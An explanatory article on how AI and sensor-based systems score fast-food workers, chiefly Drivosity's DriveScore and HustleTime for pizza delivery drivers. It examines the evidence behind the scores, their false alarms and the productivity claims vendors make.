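# AI scoring of fast-food workers: how it works, what it is used for and how to judge it

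## What was reported in November 2026, and who scores whom

Fast-food restaurants use software to score their workers. Depending on the product, the score may measure how a delivery driver brakes and corners, how courteously an order-taker speaks, or how often a cashier offers a larger size. Chains and software companies had been trying out such systems for some years when, in November 2026, the journalist Z Waite drew wide attention to several of them in a report for Capital & Main, a nonprofit news site in California. Truthout republished it on 20 November, and the business magazine Fast Company also carried it.

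*AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) gives two examples directly under its headline. The first reads: "One app measures how quickly workers walk to and from their cars." The cars are the delivery drivers' own, not those of customers waiting for kerbside pickup. The app, Drivosity's HustleTime, times a driver's walk from the store to the car, the handover of the food and the walk back.

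The second example is an app that "judges how warmly workers greet customers". The summary line doesn't name the product, but it is probably Patty, the voice assistant in headsets that Burger King was testing in February 2026. Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the headsets track how friendly employees are. Capital & Main's original summary line, reproduced in ponder's *Fast-Food Workers Face Growing AI Surveillance*, mentions Burger King and Domino's and a range from "customer interactions to driving speeds". Neither line links the warmth claim to Patty, however, and Burger King is not the only company that analyses what staff say to customers, so the identification remains uncertain.

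Identifying the product matters because products differ in whom they rate. According to Durbin, Burger King's position is that Patty is not for scoring individuals. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes a politeness score for every drive-through interaction, which managers can see. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and a finding about another vendor's warmth score would not show which is right.

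Other outlets took up the story within days. On 23 November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, posted a notice reprinting the *Fast Company* article's quotation from EPIC counsel Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, who called scoring workers on warmth "sort of pseudoscience" and warned that it could penalise accents and disabilities. The restaurant trade site QSR Web followed a day later with *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), a short, neutral summary for operators that mentions effects on scheduling, discipline and job security. The angriest article, *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026), appeared on 28 November and highlighted a remark by Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, that the companies use their workers "as guinea pigs".

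All of this coverage relies on Waite's reporting for its claims about the scoring of delivery drivers, so repeated claims are not independent confirmation. Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas, told Waite that drivers at that store must keep their driving scores above 85. Wilkins presents this as the rule at Domino's generally, but it may not apply at other stores. Neither Domino's nor Drivosity responded to Waite's requests for comment, so neither company confirmed or corrected Kearney's account in that reporting.

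### Chain, franchisee and vendor

Three companies are usually involved in scoring a worker. The chain owns the brand and sets its standards. A franchisee is a separate company that runs restaurants under that brand and usually employs the people who work in them. The vendor sells the scoring software. Chains also run some restaurants themselves and employ the workers there, so it helps to find out early who owns the restaurant.

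Franchisees can be sizeable businesses. HigherMe, which sells hiring software, interviewed the director of operations at a franchisee with 36 Domino's restaurants, who oversaw human resources for more than 500 employees. When Domino's announced early in the COVID-19 pandemic that it would hire 10,000 workers, the national campaign brought applicants to this franchisee. Although the public saw Domino's hiring, the franchisee hired the workers and had to deal with the turnover.

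The company that employs a worker is normally the one that dismisses them. Pizza Marketplace's *Domino's fires one, suspends another over encounter with paralyzed man* (2018) attributes the firing to Domino's in its headline, but to a franchise in Kingsport, Tennessee, in the article itself. The chain only called the employees' behaviour "utterly unacceptable".

It is harder to generalise about who picks the software. Drivosity sells to chains including Domino's and Papa John's, but Waite notes that the people praising HustleTime in its promotional videos are franchise owners and store managers. Local operators clearly use the product, whoever signed the contract. Burger King itself developed the Patty test, and franchisees receive what the chain supplies.

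Who can see the results varies just as much. At Kearney's store, a leaderboard shows every driver's results to the whole crew. Patty's scores go to managers, according to Entrepreneur. Head office may also be able to look up an individual worker's results, depending on the product and the contract, neither of which the worker is likely to have seen.

Suppose a driver gets a written warning for hard braking and replies that the braking avoided a crash. The franchisee's manager signed the warning but probably did not decide how many points to deduct for a hard stop. The vendor decided that, perhaps with settings its customer chose, but it employs no drivers. The chain may run the ordering system the driver logs in to, but it can answer that the driver works for somebody else. All three answers can be true, so it is hard to say who is responsible.

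Lockouts, in which workers lose access to the system they need to take deliveries or shifts, make this worse. In Kearney's words, "Drivosity can effectively fire people". Legally, a vendor doesn't fire anyone, but if a low score is enough to lock a driver out of the Domino's system, the driver may find no manager who will take responsibility for the decision.

New York State faced a similar problem in *New York v Dominos Pizza*, a case about pay rather than scores. The state alleged that workers were underpaid for overtime, for instance when they worked at more than one store, and that Domino's failed to tell franchisees about flaws in PULSE, the chain's store software. It also argued that Domino's jointly employed the franchisees' workers, citing the chain's power over hiring, firing and discipline. These are one side's allegations, and a court need not accept them. But they indicate that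 a regulator trying to hold more than the direct employer responsible will look at who controlled the software, who knew of its faults and who had a say over the staff.

### Timers, mystery shoppers and tills

Restaurants measured their staff long before AI scoring. A drive-through timer uses sensors in the lane to record when a car arrives and leaves. This time measures the crew as a whole, since a slow fryer or a customer looking for change lengthens it just as a slow cashier does.

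Friendliness needed a human judge, such as the mystery shoppers whom firms pay to pose as customers and fill in a form afterwards. These surveys mostly compare brands or ways of working. MediaPost's *How AI Is Affecting Drive-Thru Restaurant Ordering* reports figures from one such firm, Intouch Insight. Orders took 3 minutes 53 seconds with an AI voice, against an average of 4 minutes 15 seconds. Accuracy fell from 87% to 83%, but rose to 90% when employees stepped in to help. In Intouch Insight's *AI in the Drive Thru*, 67% of shoppers found one brand's automated ordering "easy and smooth", although the brand trailed the friendliness leader by 19 percentage points on the tone of its AI. Such figures may persuade a chain to change its ordering system, but a store manager can learn nothing from them about how a particular employee did on a particular shift.

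Automatic scoring software processes every delivery or conversation, while a mystery shopper samples only a handful of visits. Managers can see the results during the shift, and the software can link them to named employees. Ken Bianchi, the founder of Hoptix, which sells such software, says in AfroTech's *Fast Food Chains Utilize AI to Track Workers' Productivity* that once the data are split by employee, "you can actually start to see who's converting the most". Converting means turning an offer into a sale.

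Christl's study of retail and hospitality software for the research group Cracked Labs found that employers could already use ordinary till data to rank individual restaurant servers by guests served, average sales per guest, tips and late returns from breaks. Microphones and motion sensors worn by workers now also let employers rank them on actions such as greeting a customer or walking across the car park, which previously went unrecorded unless a supervisor happened to be watching. Employers using Frederick Taylor's scientific management studied workers one at a time in the early twentieth century, but this required people with clipboards and was expensive.

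A supervisor or mystery shopper can notice that two people are doing the work of four, but cheaper AI scoring loses that context. Mateescu says in the same AfroTech article that what managers call a productivity problem in fast food is often the result of severe understaffing. Managers can still consider that explanation when a timer shows that the whole crew is slow, but a ranking that puts one cashier last encourages them to blame the cashier.

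### What to ask of a scoring system

Six questions cover most of what a manager, worker, union representative or regulator needs to know about a system. Their order matters because later answers usually depend on earlier ones.

1. What do the sensors record? A phone's position and motion sensors, a headset microphone, a camera and a till each pick up some things and miss others. A phone can register a sudden stop. It will hold no trace of the dog that ran into the road.
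2. How does the software turn the recording into a number? Somebody chose which manoeuvres cost points or which phrases count as friendly. Somebody also chose whether the number rates a person, a shift or a restaurant, and sales material can be vague about this.
3. What does the number trigger? There is often a threshold, a score below which something happens to the worker, such as coaching, a written warning or a lockout. It helps to know whether a person looks at the case before anything happens.
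4. How often is the number wrong? The errors that hurt workers most directly are false alarms, recorded faults where the worker did nothing wrong. An average error rate is not enough if the mistakes fall mainly on people with a particular accent. How much error is tolerable depends on the third answer: a figure that a trainer glances at once a month can be rougher than one that costs somebody a job.
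5. Does scoring achieve what the buyer wanted from it? Software could measure braking perfectly and still leave the number of crashes where it was.
6. Is the system lawful where the restaurant is? The answer can turn on the recording itself, on whom the score disadvantages, or on what the employer told staff beforehand. An accurate and useful system can still fail here.

The evidence on these questions is thin, and it comes from people with very different interests. Workers' accounts are the best source on what happens inside a store, but there are few of them. Kearney's is unusually informative because Kearney has seen the procedure both as a driver and as a driver captain, who has to write up other drivers, though it is still one person's experience at one store.

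Vendors publish much more. Their pages are decent evidence of what a product measures, and they sometimes clarify a point that a chain would rather leave vague. For example, Chang (2024), in *Tech@Work*, quotes a case study in which the vendor of Riley, a system that records audio and video in fast-food restaurants, advertises "individual performance scores" for Dairy Queen employees. But these pages are sales material, so they are poor evidence of whether scoring works. Company statements such as Burger King's need similar care. They commit the company to a description of its system, which is useful in a dispute, but they do not show how a manager in a particular restaurant uses it.

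Independent research exists, but most of it covers other industries or does not look closely at daily practice. Christl's work shows what employers can do with the software, but not how they use it. The closest parallel to scoring speech through a headset comes from call centres. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed British call centres in telecoms and finance, where 81.3% of respondents faced constant voice recording, typically with software that also rates the emotion in a call. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores. They felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct mistakes and staff could challenge a result. This finding is about attitudes rather than accuracy, and speech is easier to record clearly at a quiet desk than next to a fryer.

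The psychologist Cornelius König, who has reviewed research on whether monitoring changes behaviour in workplaces generally, told Scientific American that workers may improve briefly but then tend to return to their normal routines because "they become habituated". If restaurant workers do the same, a vendor's before-and-after comparison from the first few weeks will overstate the lasting gain.

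## Scoring how delivery drivers drive

DriveScore is Drivosity's rating of how a delivery driver drives, and it appears to be the score on the leaderboard at Corrin Kearney's store. It starts at 100 and loses points for speeding and for hard braking, acceleration or cornering. CalAmp, which makes the sensors, reported in a 2023 case study that Drivosity tracked 45,000 to 50,000 drivers in an average month. Drivosity's customers included three of the four largest pizza delivery brands in the United States, and both company-owned stores and franchisees used the product.

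Stores buy driver scoring partly to hold down insurance costs. Pizza drivers mostly use their own cars and their own policies, and a serious crash can cost more than such a policy pays. Store owners cover the gap with "hired and non-owned auto" insurance. Its price has risen with crash losses, and owners use the scores to bargain with insurers, according to CalAmp. An insurer pricing a whole fleet can tolerate a good deal of error in each driver's score because many of the errors cancel out, but they don't cancel out when a store uses one driver's score to decide on a written warning.

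### From the car to the screen

Driver scoring uses ordinary telematics, which records a vehicle's position and movement. GPS supplies the position and speed, and a motion sensor called an accelerometer measures how sharply the car speeds up, slows down or turns. Engineers express this in g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 0.30 g, the push on the driver equals 30% of the driver's weight.

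The software then has to pick out events, usually by comparing each reading with a limit. On a corner, the sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the turn. If the limit is 0.30 g (2.94 metres per second squared) and the turn has a radius of 15 m, a driver reaches the limit at the square root of 2.94 × 15, which is 6.6 metres per second, or about 15 mph. The same turn produces 0.20 g at 12 mph and 0.54 g at 20 mph. Because the speed is squared, driving two or three miles an hour faster can be enough for the software to record a fault.

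CalAmp mentions a cornering limit of 0.30 g when describing the research behind DriveScore, but doesn't say that the software uses it, so the actual limit may be different. CalAmp gives no figure for braking or acceleration.

To detect speeding, the software has to match the car's position to a road on a map and compare the car's speed with that road's limit. GPS can be several metres out, and many Texas highways have a frontage road with a lower limit right beside them, so a driver doing a legal 60 mph on the highway could look like one doing 60 in a 45 zone. Drivosity advertises a "unique speed limit validation process" that it says guarantees fair evaluation, but does not explain how it works. A picture on the same page is described as "Speed Limit updater", so someone may be able to correct a wrong limit.

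Next, the software takes off points, but neither company publishes how many. Suppose, for illustration, that each event takes off five points. Three events then bring a driver down to 85, the mark that drivers at Kearney's store have to stay above. If the rule ignores distance, three events in two miles count the same as three in twelve, although the longer trip has more corners and traffic lights. A sensible rule would allow for distance, and perhaps also for severity, so that a turn at 0.31 g took off fewer points than one at 0.60 g. Drivosity may do both. It is also unclear how the scores for single trips are combined into a score for a driver. Waite describes a score for each trip, whereas in CalAmp's account the driver starts with 100.

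The result then goes up in the store, typically on a 55-inch screen. One Domino's driver quoted on Drivosity's *For Drivers* page gets a score after every run and aims for 100 each time. CalAmp presents the screen as a form of transparency, and it does show drivers their scores. But to drive differently or dispute a score, a driver also needs to know where on the trip they lost points. Drivosity's product page has pictures described as a "Trip Card" and a "Speeding Marker", which suggests that the system keeps such details. Whether drivers can look them up may depend on the store.

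### Roof signs and phones

CalAmp states that "employers cannot install telematics devices in employee-owned cars." Drivosity got round this by putting the device in the illuminated sign on the delivery car's roof. Drivers take a sign from a charging rack in the store and attach it to their car with four magnets for the shift. Drivosity offers other devices for company-owned cars and for areas where a branded sign would attract thieves.

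Scott Tanis, then Drivosity's vice president of operations, told CalAmp that drivers sometimes throw the signs against the wall and don't mount them the same way round each time. The software therefore has to work out which way is forward before it can separate braking from cornering. Tanis says the unit calibrates very quickly as the car leaves the store. An error of 20 degrees does little harm, because a 0.30 g stop still reads as 0.28 g, but an error of 90 degrees would record every corner as a hard stop or a hard start.

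Drivosity tells drivers that its technology "doesn't require use of personal cell phones and data plans", but Kearney's store asked drivers to install an app on their own phones and keep it open throughout the shift. Wilkins also describes the monitoring as running on personal devices.

What changed is not public. Drivosity may have added a phone version for stores that don't want the signs. The app may also belong to another company, since Waite writes only that it "uses technology from Drivosity". Or the sign may still measure the driving while the app only displays the results, though in Kearney's account the app itself does the tracking. The signs may still be on sale. *Drive Smarter, Deliver Excellence with Drivosity*, a sales page from HTH, which makes the signs, offers GPS-equipped signs with DriveScore.

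A store might prefer phones because it then has no signs to buy, charge or replace after a theft. FICO, the credit-scoring company, says that a rival driving app called Mentor needs no installation in the vehicle, requires no hardware except a smartphone, and moves with the driver from car to car. FICO specifically recommends Mentor for "grey fleet" drivers, who use their own cars for work.

The sign probably gives cleaner measurements because magnets hold it still relative to the car, while a phone slides around in a cup holder and leaves the car in the driver's pocket at every delivery. Software can use GPS to correct for much of this, but a phone that falls into the footwell during a gentle stop may still record a jolt that looks like a hard stop. Hills affect both devices. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.05 g to the braking an accelerometer registers, so a stop at 0.26 g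 reads as 0.31 g unless the software corrects for the slope. Unlike the rooftop sign, a phone can record when the driver handles it, and Mentor counts "distraction events".

Outside working hours, the sign is clearly better for privacy than an app on a personal phone, because the sign goes back on the rack and collects nothing about the driver at home, while the phone goes home with the driver. Kearney's store wanted the app open during the shift, which suggests that it records only then, but drivers should check whether the phone's settings let it see their location at all times or only while they are using it. The sign and the app differ less during the shift. Drivosity's store display flags drivers who have been stationary for a long time. The company presents this as a way to notice a robbery or a medical emergency, but it will also reveal a long break.

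Using an app instead of a sign also shifts costs from the store, which pays for the sign, to the driver, who has to supply the phone, battery and mobile data. Before anyone installs the app, it is worth asking whether the store will reimburse any of that.

### The study behind the score

CalAmp calls the four behaviours "ideal indicators of driver safety" and cites a 2009 study by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to CalAmp, the study found that unsafe drivers were about twice as likely to brake harshly, to turn at more than 0.30 g, and to drive and accelerate at inappropriate speeds.

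Researchers at Virginia Tech carried out the study, *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2009), for the agency. They used recordings from about 100 cars that commuters around Washington, DC, owned or had been lent. The cars had carried accelerometers, radar and cameras covering five views for about a year. The researchers grouped 101 drivers by how many crashes and near-crashes each was at least partly at fault for per million miles. The 39 with fewer than 200 counted as safe, the 47 with 200 to 900 as moderately safe, and the 15 with more than 900 as unsafe. They then counted how often each group turned, braked and accelerated hard in ordinary driving, sorting these events by g-force into bands that started at 0.30 g.

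Unsafe drivers exceeded the 0.30 g threshold significantly more often than the other two groups in both braking and turning, and safe drivers exceeded it least often. This is evidence for using a score that penalises hard braking and hard cornering.

The evidence on acceleration is much weaker. Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly, and a difference appeared only in the lowest band. These are the rates per million miles that Klauer and colleagues give for the three lowest bands:

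| Acceleration | Safe drivers | Moderately safe drivers | Unsafe drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.39 g | 39,369 | 28,590 | 72,825 |
| 0.40–0.49 g | 8,050 | 2,269 | 6,762 |
| 0.50–0.59 g | 2,094 | 237 | 395 |

In the lowest acceleration band, the unsafe drivers' rate was 1.85 times that of the safe drivers, which may be where CalAmp's "about twice as likely" comes from. But the moderately safe drivers accelerated hard less often than the safe ones, and above 0.40 g the safe drivers accelerated hard more often than the unsafe ones. The differences in the upper bands could be noise, but either way they don't justify taking off more points for harder acceleration.

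The evidence on speeding comes from trained staff who watched the video and judged whether the speed was inappropriate, not from comparing the cars' speeds with a map of limits. Inappropriate speed was among the behaviours the staff noted most often in crashes.

The participants were commuters, so the findings may not fully apply to delivery drivers, who may be looking for a house number in the dark. The unsafe group had only 15 people, with an average age of 27 against 39 for the safe group, so inexperience may explain both their hard braking and their crashes. The recordings also held 761 near-crashes and only 69 crashes with complete data. A near-crash by definition involves a violent manoeuvre to avoid a collision, so some drivers will have landed in the unsafe group partly because they braked hard. This can't fully explain the result, because the team counted hard braking over randomly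 sampled trips and at much lower forces. The researchers left it to future work to calculate how much a habit of braking or turning hard raises a driver's risk of crashing.

Drivosity makes a much larger claim. It tells drivers that aggressive driving can raise the likelihood of an accident "by as much as 450 times" compared with driving in the safe DriveScore range. Drivosity's *For Business* uses the same multiple for the reduction in risk that customers can see after one day. Neither passage cites a source. In the NHTSA study, the unsafe group averaged 2,113 crashes and near-crashes per million miles and the safe group averaged 63. The ratio is about 33, even though the researchers sorted drivers into groups by this same rate.

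The study's figures also imply that a score for one trip is mostly luck, so it is better to wait before judging a driver. At the rates in the table, a safe driver accelerates at 0.30 to 0.39 g about once every 25 miles and an unsafe one about once every 14. Over a 75-mile shift, the safe driver would average roughly three such events and the unsafe one five or six. If the events fall at random, about one safe driver in five will have five or more in a given shift, and about one unsafe driver in five will have three or fewer. After 20 shifts the expected totals are about 59 and 109, and chance will rarely hide the difference. Work Truck describes a competing product, from Driver Technologies, that gives a driver no score until it has recorded 10 hours of driving.

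### Hard stops, short ramps and false alarms

Kearney told Waite that drivers can lose points for braking suddenly to avoid a collision or for accelerating quickly to merge onto a highway. They then have to choose between losing points and risking an accident.

On a dry road, a car travelling at 30 mph can stop within two seconds and 13 metres of the driver pressing the brake, if the driver brakes hard, at about 0.7 g. Keeping the braking below 0.30 g means the stop takes more than four and a half seconds and 31 metres. If another car pulls out 20 metres ahead of the point where the driver starts braking, the driver can avoid hitting it only by braking hard enough to have a fault recorded.

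Two drivers on the same street might both brake at 0.7 g, one after looking up from a text message to find the traffic stopped, and the other, who was watching the road, because a child ran out. Both recordings would show a car going from 30 mph to zero in two seconds. Any formula given the same numbers will deduct the same number of points, and a more sophisticated formula won't help because the data doesn't include the child.

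Research on near-crashes supports both sides. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used the same Washington recordings to check whether drivers had braked, steered or otherwise reacted before each event. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, drivers had reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. A sharp reaction often kept a near-crash from becoming a crash. But they also found that each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with a crash frequency 1.23 times as high. Someone who makes an emergency stop every week is probably following too closely or looking up too late. A long run of hard stops is therefore a reasonable cause for concern, but it is unfair to punish a driver for a single one without asking what happened.

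The NHTSA researchers had people check video to confirm the danger that sensors flagged. Their software picked out suspicious moments, such as braking at 0.6 g or more, or somewhat gentler braking with another vehicle close ahead. Klauer and colleagues report that staff viewed more than 110,000 of these moments to confirm 10,548 genuine safety events, fewer than one in ten. The researchers had deliberately set the triggers loosely to miss very little, so this is not an estimate of DriveScore's false alarm rate, for which no figure is public. It does show how much they needed the video to tell real danger from false alarms. A store manager with a roof sign or a phone app has no such video. The rival score from Driver Technologies adds an outward-facing camera for this reason, which somewhat reduces the privacy of everybody on the street.

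Kearney's complaint about merging is, if anything, stronger than the one about braking. A driver going 30 mph with 100 metres of ramp left to reach 65 mph traffic must accelerate at an average of 0.34 g, which is close to full throttle in an ordinary small car. With 200 metres, the driver needs only 0.17 g. The short ramp therefore causes the fault, and acceleration is also the behaviour for which the NHTSA study offers the least support.

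The score can also miss risky driving. A driver can type a message at a steady 35 mph on a straight road and keep a perfect 100. Doing something else while driving was the only risky behaviour common to the crashes, near-crashes and lesser incidents that Klauer's team studied, and none of DriveScore's four measures directly detects it.

Drivosity argues that the score protects drivers. Residents complain about reckless delivery drivers, and some managers have told the company that more than half of those complaints are unfounded. A GPS record can show that the driver was going 28 mph, or was never on that street. This is a real benefit, but it requires only the record and a manager willing to look at it, not a score. Drivers who want to rely on the record should make sure they can get a copy.

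Drivosity also promises savings. It says drivers who stop braking and accelerating hard have reported spending $20 to $40 a week less on fuel, with less wear on brakes and tyres. Smoother driving does save fuel, and people who deliver in their own cars will notice the difference. The individual testimonials are less believable. One Domino's driver says his or her fuel bill fell from $60 a day to $45 every two or three days. Over a five-day week that would save around $200, at least five times the savings the company reports. Drivosity adds that aggressive driving gains only about 90 seconds per delivery, and quotes a Papa John's driver who no longer feels rushed. Many drivers may well like being scored, but a vendor's website is not reliable evidence of how many.

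### How much of this is AI

Drivosity's published scoring method doesn't need AI. It compares a reading with a limit and subtracts points, which is a simple fixed rule. The company nevertheless describes what it sells as "cutting edge GPS and AI", and Kearney also thinks of the score as AI: "The AI can tell you you haven't driven well enough and you get fired." A trade-press item from the COVID-19 pandemic, QSR Magazine's *Drivosity Supports Drive Toward Home Delivery*, described the company's product as "location technology and analytics".

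The process could still use software that learns from data. Such software might distinguish a pothole from a hard stop, work out how the sign or phone is oriented, or check speed limits against how fast people drive on a road. It might also use past crash records to set the number of points for each event. That last use would matter most to drivers, because no person would have directly decided how many points a hard stop carries.

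A patent could settle whether DriveScore uses AI, since an inventor has to describe an invention well enough for others to reproduce it. Drivosity's *Drive Success, Deliver Excellence* calls DriveScore "patented" and a "unique scoring algorithm", but gives no patent number. No patent in Drivosity's name is easy to find, though one may exist under the name of an inventor or another company. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2021* lists at least one patent for this kind of scoring, US patent 11021166, "Systems and methods for driver scoring with machine learning", dated June 2021, but does not connect it to Drivosity or DriveScore. On the available evidence, DriveScore is most likely a points rule applied to data from good sensors, and the advertised use of AI is unproven.

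Wilkins calls the score a "black box" and reports that employees do not find it transparently explained. For drivers, that description is fair whether or not the score uses AI, because a secret rule is just as opaque as a secret model. If the vendor discloses how a rule-based score works, anyone can redo the calculation. For example, they can see that a reading of 0.34 g exceeded the limit of 0.30 g and how many points the trip lost as a result. With a learned model, even then the vendor may struggle to give a reason that a driver could check.

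Drivosity has not published its limits for braking, acceleration and cornering, or how long a reading has to stay above them. It also has not published how many points a driver loses for each event, how far over the speed limit a driver may go, or whether the score allows for distance, rain or hills. Stores that buy the product may be able to see some of this. Drivosity also does not say publicly whether a manager can remove an event from the record after hearing what happened, which is the most useful thing to know for a driver who has just braked hard to avoid a child.

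## Timing drivers when they are on foot

HustleTime, Drivosity's other set of measurements, covers three parts of a delivery when the driver isn't driving. Seatbelt Time runs from accepting a delivery to leaving the store. At-The-Door Time is the time spent at the customer's location. Lot Time is how long the driver takes to return to the store and check in after a delivery.

Read literally, that definition of Lot Time includes the drive back, so a driver could improve it by speeding. In CalAmp's case study, the interval instead starts when the driver arrives back at the store, and none of the three intervals includes driving. It is worth confirming which definition a store's reports use.

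HustleTime measures how long employees take, although Waite describes it as measuring how fast they walk. The definitions don't account for how far they have to walk.

### How the clocks start and stop

Drivosity says its GPS technology tracks delivery stages automatically, so drivers don't have to enter each arrival and departure on a phone. It doesn't explain how, but the usual method is a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map. Software checks the vehicle's position against the boundary and records the time of each crossing. TomTom's *Creating an App for Efficient and Convenient Delivery Services*, a guide for developers, also describes "dwell" alerts for drivers who stay inside a geofence too long. It suggests following up on these alerts because the driver may be unable to find the entrance.

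Geofences around the store and the customer's address would supply four of the six times that HustleTime needs. The other two are when the driver accepts a delivery and when they check in afterwards. The car is parked both times, so its position can't reveal them. They probably come from the store's ordering system, where the driver may still have to press something.

A GPS unit in a roof sign tracks the car, not the driver, so At-The-Door Time measures how long the car was near the address. A driver who runs to the door and back and then reads messages for a minute can get the same time as one who walks slowly. A phone app could track the driver to the door, though GPS works poorly inside buildings.

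Drivosity doesn't publish the size of its boundaries. If a boundary is 100 metres from the customer's door, a car at 25 mph takes about nine seconds to reach the door and another nine to leave, so about 18 seconds of driving count as time at the door. Waite reports that customers in Drivosity's promotional videos praise tracking "down to the second", but a time shown in seconds can be less accurate than that.

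### What the driver controls

Drivosity calls these intervals key moments that drivers control. That is partly true, as some ordinary causes of delay show:

| Interval | Within the driver's control | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt Time | Loading the car, checking the order, setting the route | A late pizza, a missing drink, a distant parking space, a wait to turn onto the road |
| At-The-Door Time | Walking pace, phoning ahead | Stairs, a locked lobby, a slow lift, a customer who doesn't answer |
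| Lot Time | Going straight inside | A full car park, a queue to check in |

The address can easily affect a driver's time on foot more than their pace does. Suppose one customer lives in a house 20 metres from the kerb and another on the third floor of a block 80 metres away. If the driver walks at 1.4 metres per second on level ground and takes 15 seconds on each of the three flights of stairs, the round trip takes 29 seconds to the house and about 3 minutes 24 seconds to the flat. Walking 20% faster would save five seconds at the house, far less than the almost three minutes added by delivering to the flat instead.

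Some of the tasks that drivers do control are not worth hurrying. A driver who skips checking the order leaves sooner but may have to come back for a missing item. A driver can also shorten Seatbelt Time by setting the route at the first red light instead of before pulling out, and DriveScore wouldn't penalise this. Timing drivers in the car park can therefore make their driving more dangerous.

### What 12 to 24% more deliveries would take

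Drivosity advertises "up to 12-24% more deliveries per hour" for DrivosityEDGE, the product that includes HustleTime. It provides no study or store data with the figure, but a rough calculation can show how much of the gain could come from time saved on foot.

If a driver makes three deliveries an hour, one per trip, and never waits for an order, each cycle lasts 20 minutes. In this example, the driver spends 5 of those minutes on foot and 15 driving, and the driving time can't change.

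- For 12% more deliveries, the driver has to make 3.36 an hour, one every 17.9 minutes. That means saving about 2.1 minutes per cycle, or 43% of the time on foot.
- For 24% more, the driver has to make 3.72 an hour, one every 16.1 minutes. That means saving about 3.9 minutes, or 77% of the time on foot, which leaves little more than a minute for getting to the car, handing over the food and getting back inside.

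If drivers spend eight minutes of the cycle on foot instead of five, the cuts needed in that time shrink to 27% and 48%. So a store where drivers dawdle might gain 12% just from drivers hurrying, but a gain of 24% almost certainly needs something else.

Smaller delivery areas could produce the increase in deliveries per hour. In early 2020, QSR Magazine reported that Domino's was opening stores closer together and that delivery times in those areas fell by about two minutes on average. In the example, cutting two minutes from the drive out would allow 11% more deliveries, and cutting two minutes from the drive back as well would allow 25% more. Drivosity's customers also use its data to redraw their delivery areas, and CalAmp mentions one in Florida that built an extra store as a result. If a store with a smaller area reports more deliveries per hour, faster walking may not have contributed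 to the increase.

Carrying two orders on one trip has a similar effect. If a second order adds 10 minutes to a 20-minute trip, and one trip in four carries two, deliveries per hour rise by 11%. Better coordination with the kitchen also helps. Domino's stores use GPS tracking to see when drivers are close and have the next pizzas ready, which the chain's chief executive at the time said had lowered turn times a bit. A newer Domino's system holds an order back from the kitchen when no driver will return in time to take it. Eberly reports in *Domino’s Invests in E-Commerce and Store Systems to Support Growth* (2026) that about six stores were using it.

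A store can also raise its deliveries per driver-hour by having fewer drivers on shift, because the figure depends on orders as well as effort. On a quiet night, a driver who gets back two minutes sooner just waits two minutes longer for the next order, but sending one of four drivers home raises the average for the other three. Drivosity advertises live tracking partly as a way to keep labour costs down.

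Drivosity's other claim, that customers wait five minutes less on average, is even harder to attribute to walking. Lot Time comes after the customer has the food, so reducing it can shorten only the next customer's wait. In the example, even a driver who spent no time on foot could not cut a customer's wait by five minutes.

### Feet and street

Scott Tanis of Drivosity told CalAmp, "We want drivers to hustle on their feet, but not on the street." HustleTime rewards speed in the car park and on the stairs, while DriveScore deducts points for speeding on the road. If the intervals HustleTime measures really exclude driving, drivers can't improve them by speeding, which makes this design safer than a single time limit for the whole delivery.

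Domino's used to give customers $3 back if a pizza took more than 30 minutes. *Domino's Fatalities Raise Safety Issue in Fast-Food Industry* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1989) quoted a spokesman who defended the guarantee by saying that "the speed of our system is in the store." Ideally, a pizza was ready in eight and a half minutes, which left 21 and a half for a drive of one or two miles. But the store automatically counted a pizza as late only if it wasn't ready within 25 minutes. A driver who got one at minute 24 had six minutes left, so a two-mile trip meant averaging 20 mph, including stop signs and the walk to the door. Safety experts said the guarantee encouraged speeding. Domino's dropped it in December 1993, days after a jury awarded nearly $79 million to a woman whose car was hit by a Domino's driver who had run a red light, according to *Jury Award Ends Domino's 30-Minute Delivery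 Pledge* in the Los Angeles Times.

HustleTime sets no limit for the whole trip, but stores that use it may still care about the total. DrivosityEDGE also reports Customer Wait Time, and a Papa John's executive quoted by Drivosity (2019) gave both faster deliveries and driver safety as reasons for using the company's tracking, which was then in more than 1,000 Papa John's restaurants. A driver who loses four minutes at a locked lobby can't make up all of that time on foot. In the worked example, even the 90 seconds or so gained by aggressive driving would allow 8% more deliveries, and saving that much time on foot would require cutting walking and waiting by 30%.

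The best evidence on how drivers respond to such conflicting signals comes from app-based work. For *Do you speed when you dash?*, Hagan-Haynes, Brooks-Russell and colleagues (2026) collected 87 posts and 1,970 comments about driving speed from Reddit forums for DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats drivers, and sorted the reasons drivers gave for speeding or not speeding. In 51 posts and comments, drivers described speeding to keep their on-time ratings up, often after a restaurant or traffic had delayed them. In 98, they mentioned company monitoring of their speed, generally as a reason to slow down. One driver who slowed whenever the app showed their speed in red asked whether the company wanted punctual deliveries or legal driving.

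These counts show what drivers talk about, not how often they speed. Reddit users are also younger and more often male than drivers in general, and nobody checked that the people posting were drivers. Still, the accounts show that drivers can face both a penalty for speeding and pressure to speed. Hagan-Haynes and colleagues also cite British research in which delivery drivers with telematics in their vehicles still felt pressure to speed and take risks to meet their schedules.

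The way drivers are paid also matters. In 17 posts and comments, drivers discussed being paid for their time instead of per delivery, and some said they no longer felt the need to rush. One now drove at the speed limit and walked at a normal pace. Drivers employed by a pizza store usually get an hourly wage, which should protect them from some of the pressure to rush. In British research that the study cites, motorcycle riders employed by restaurants were less likely to break speed rules than those working through apps. A store that ties shifts or discipline to deliveries per hour would remove some of that protection.

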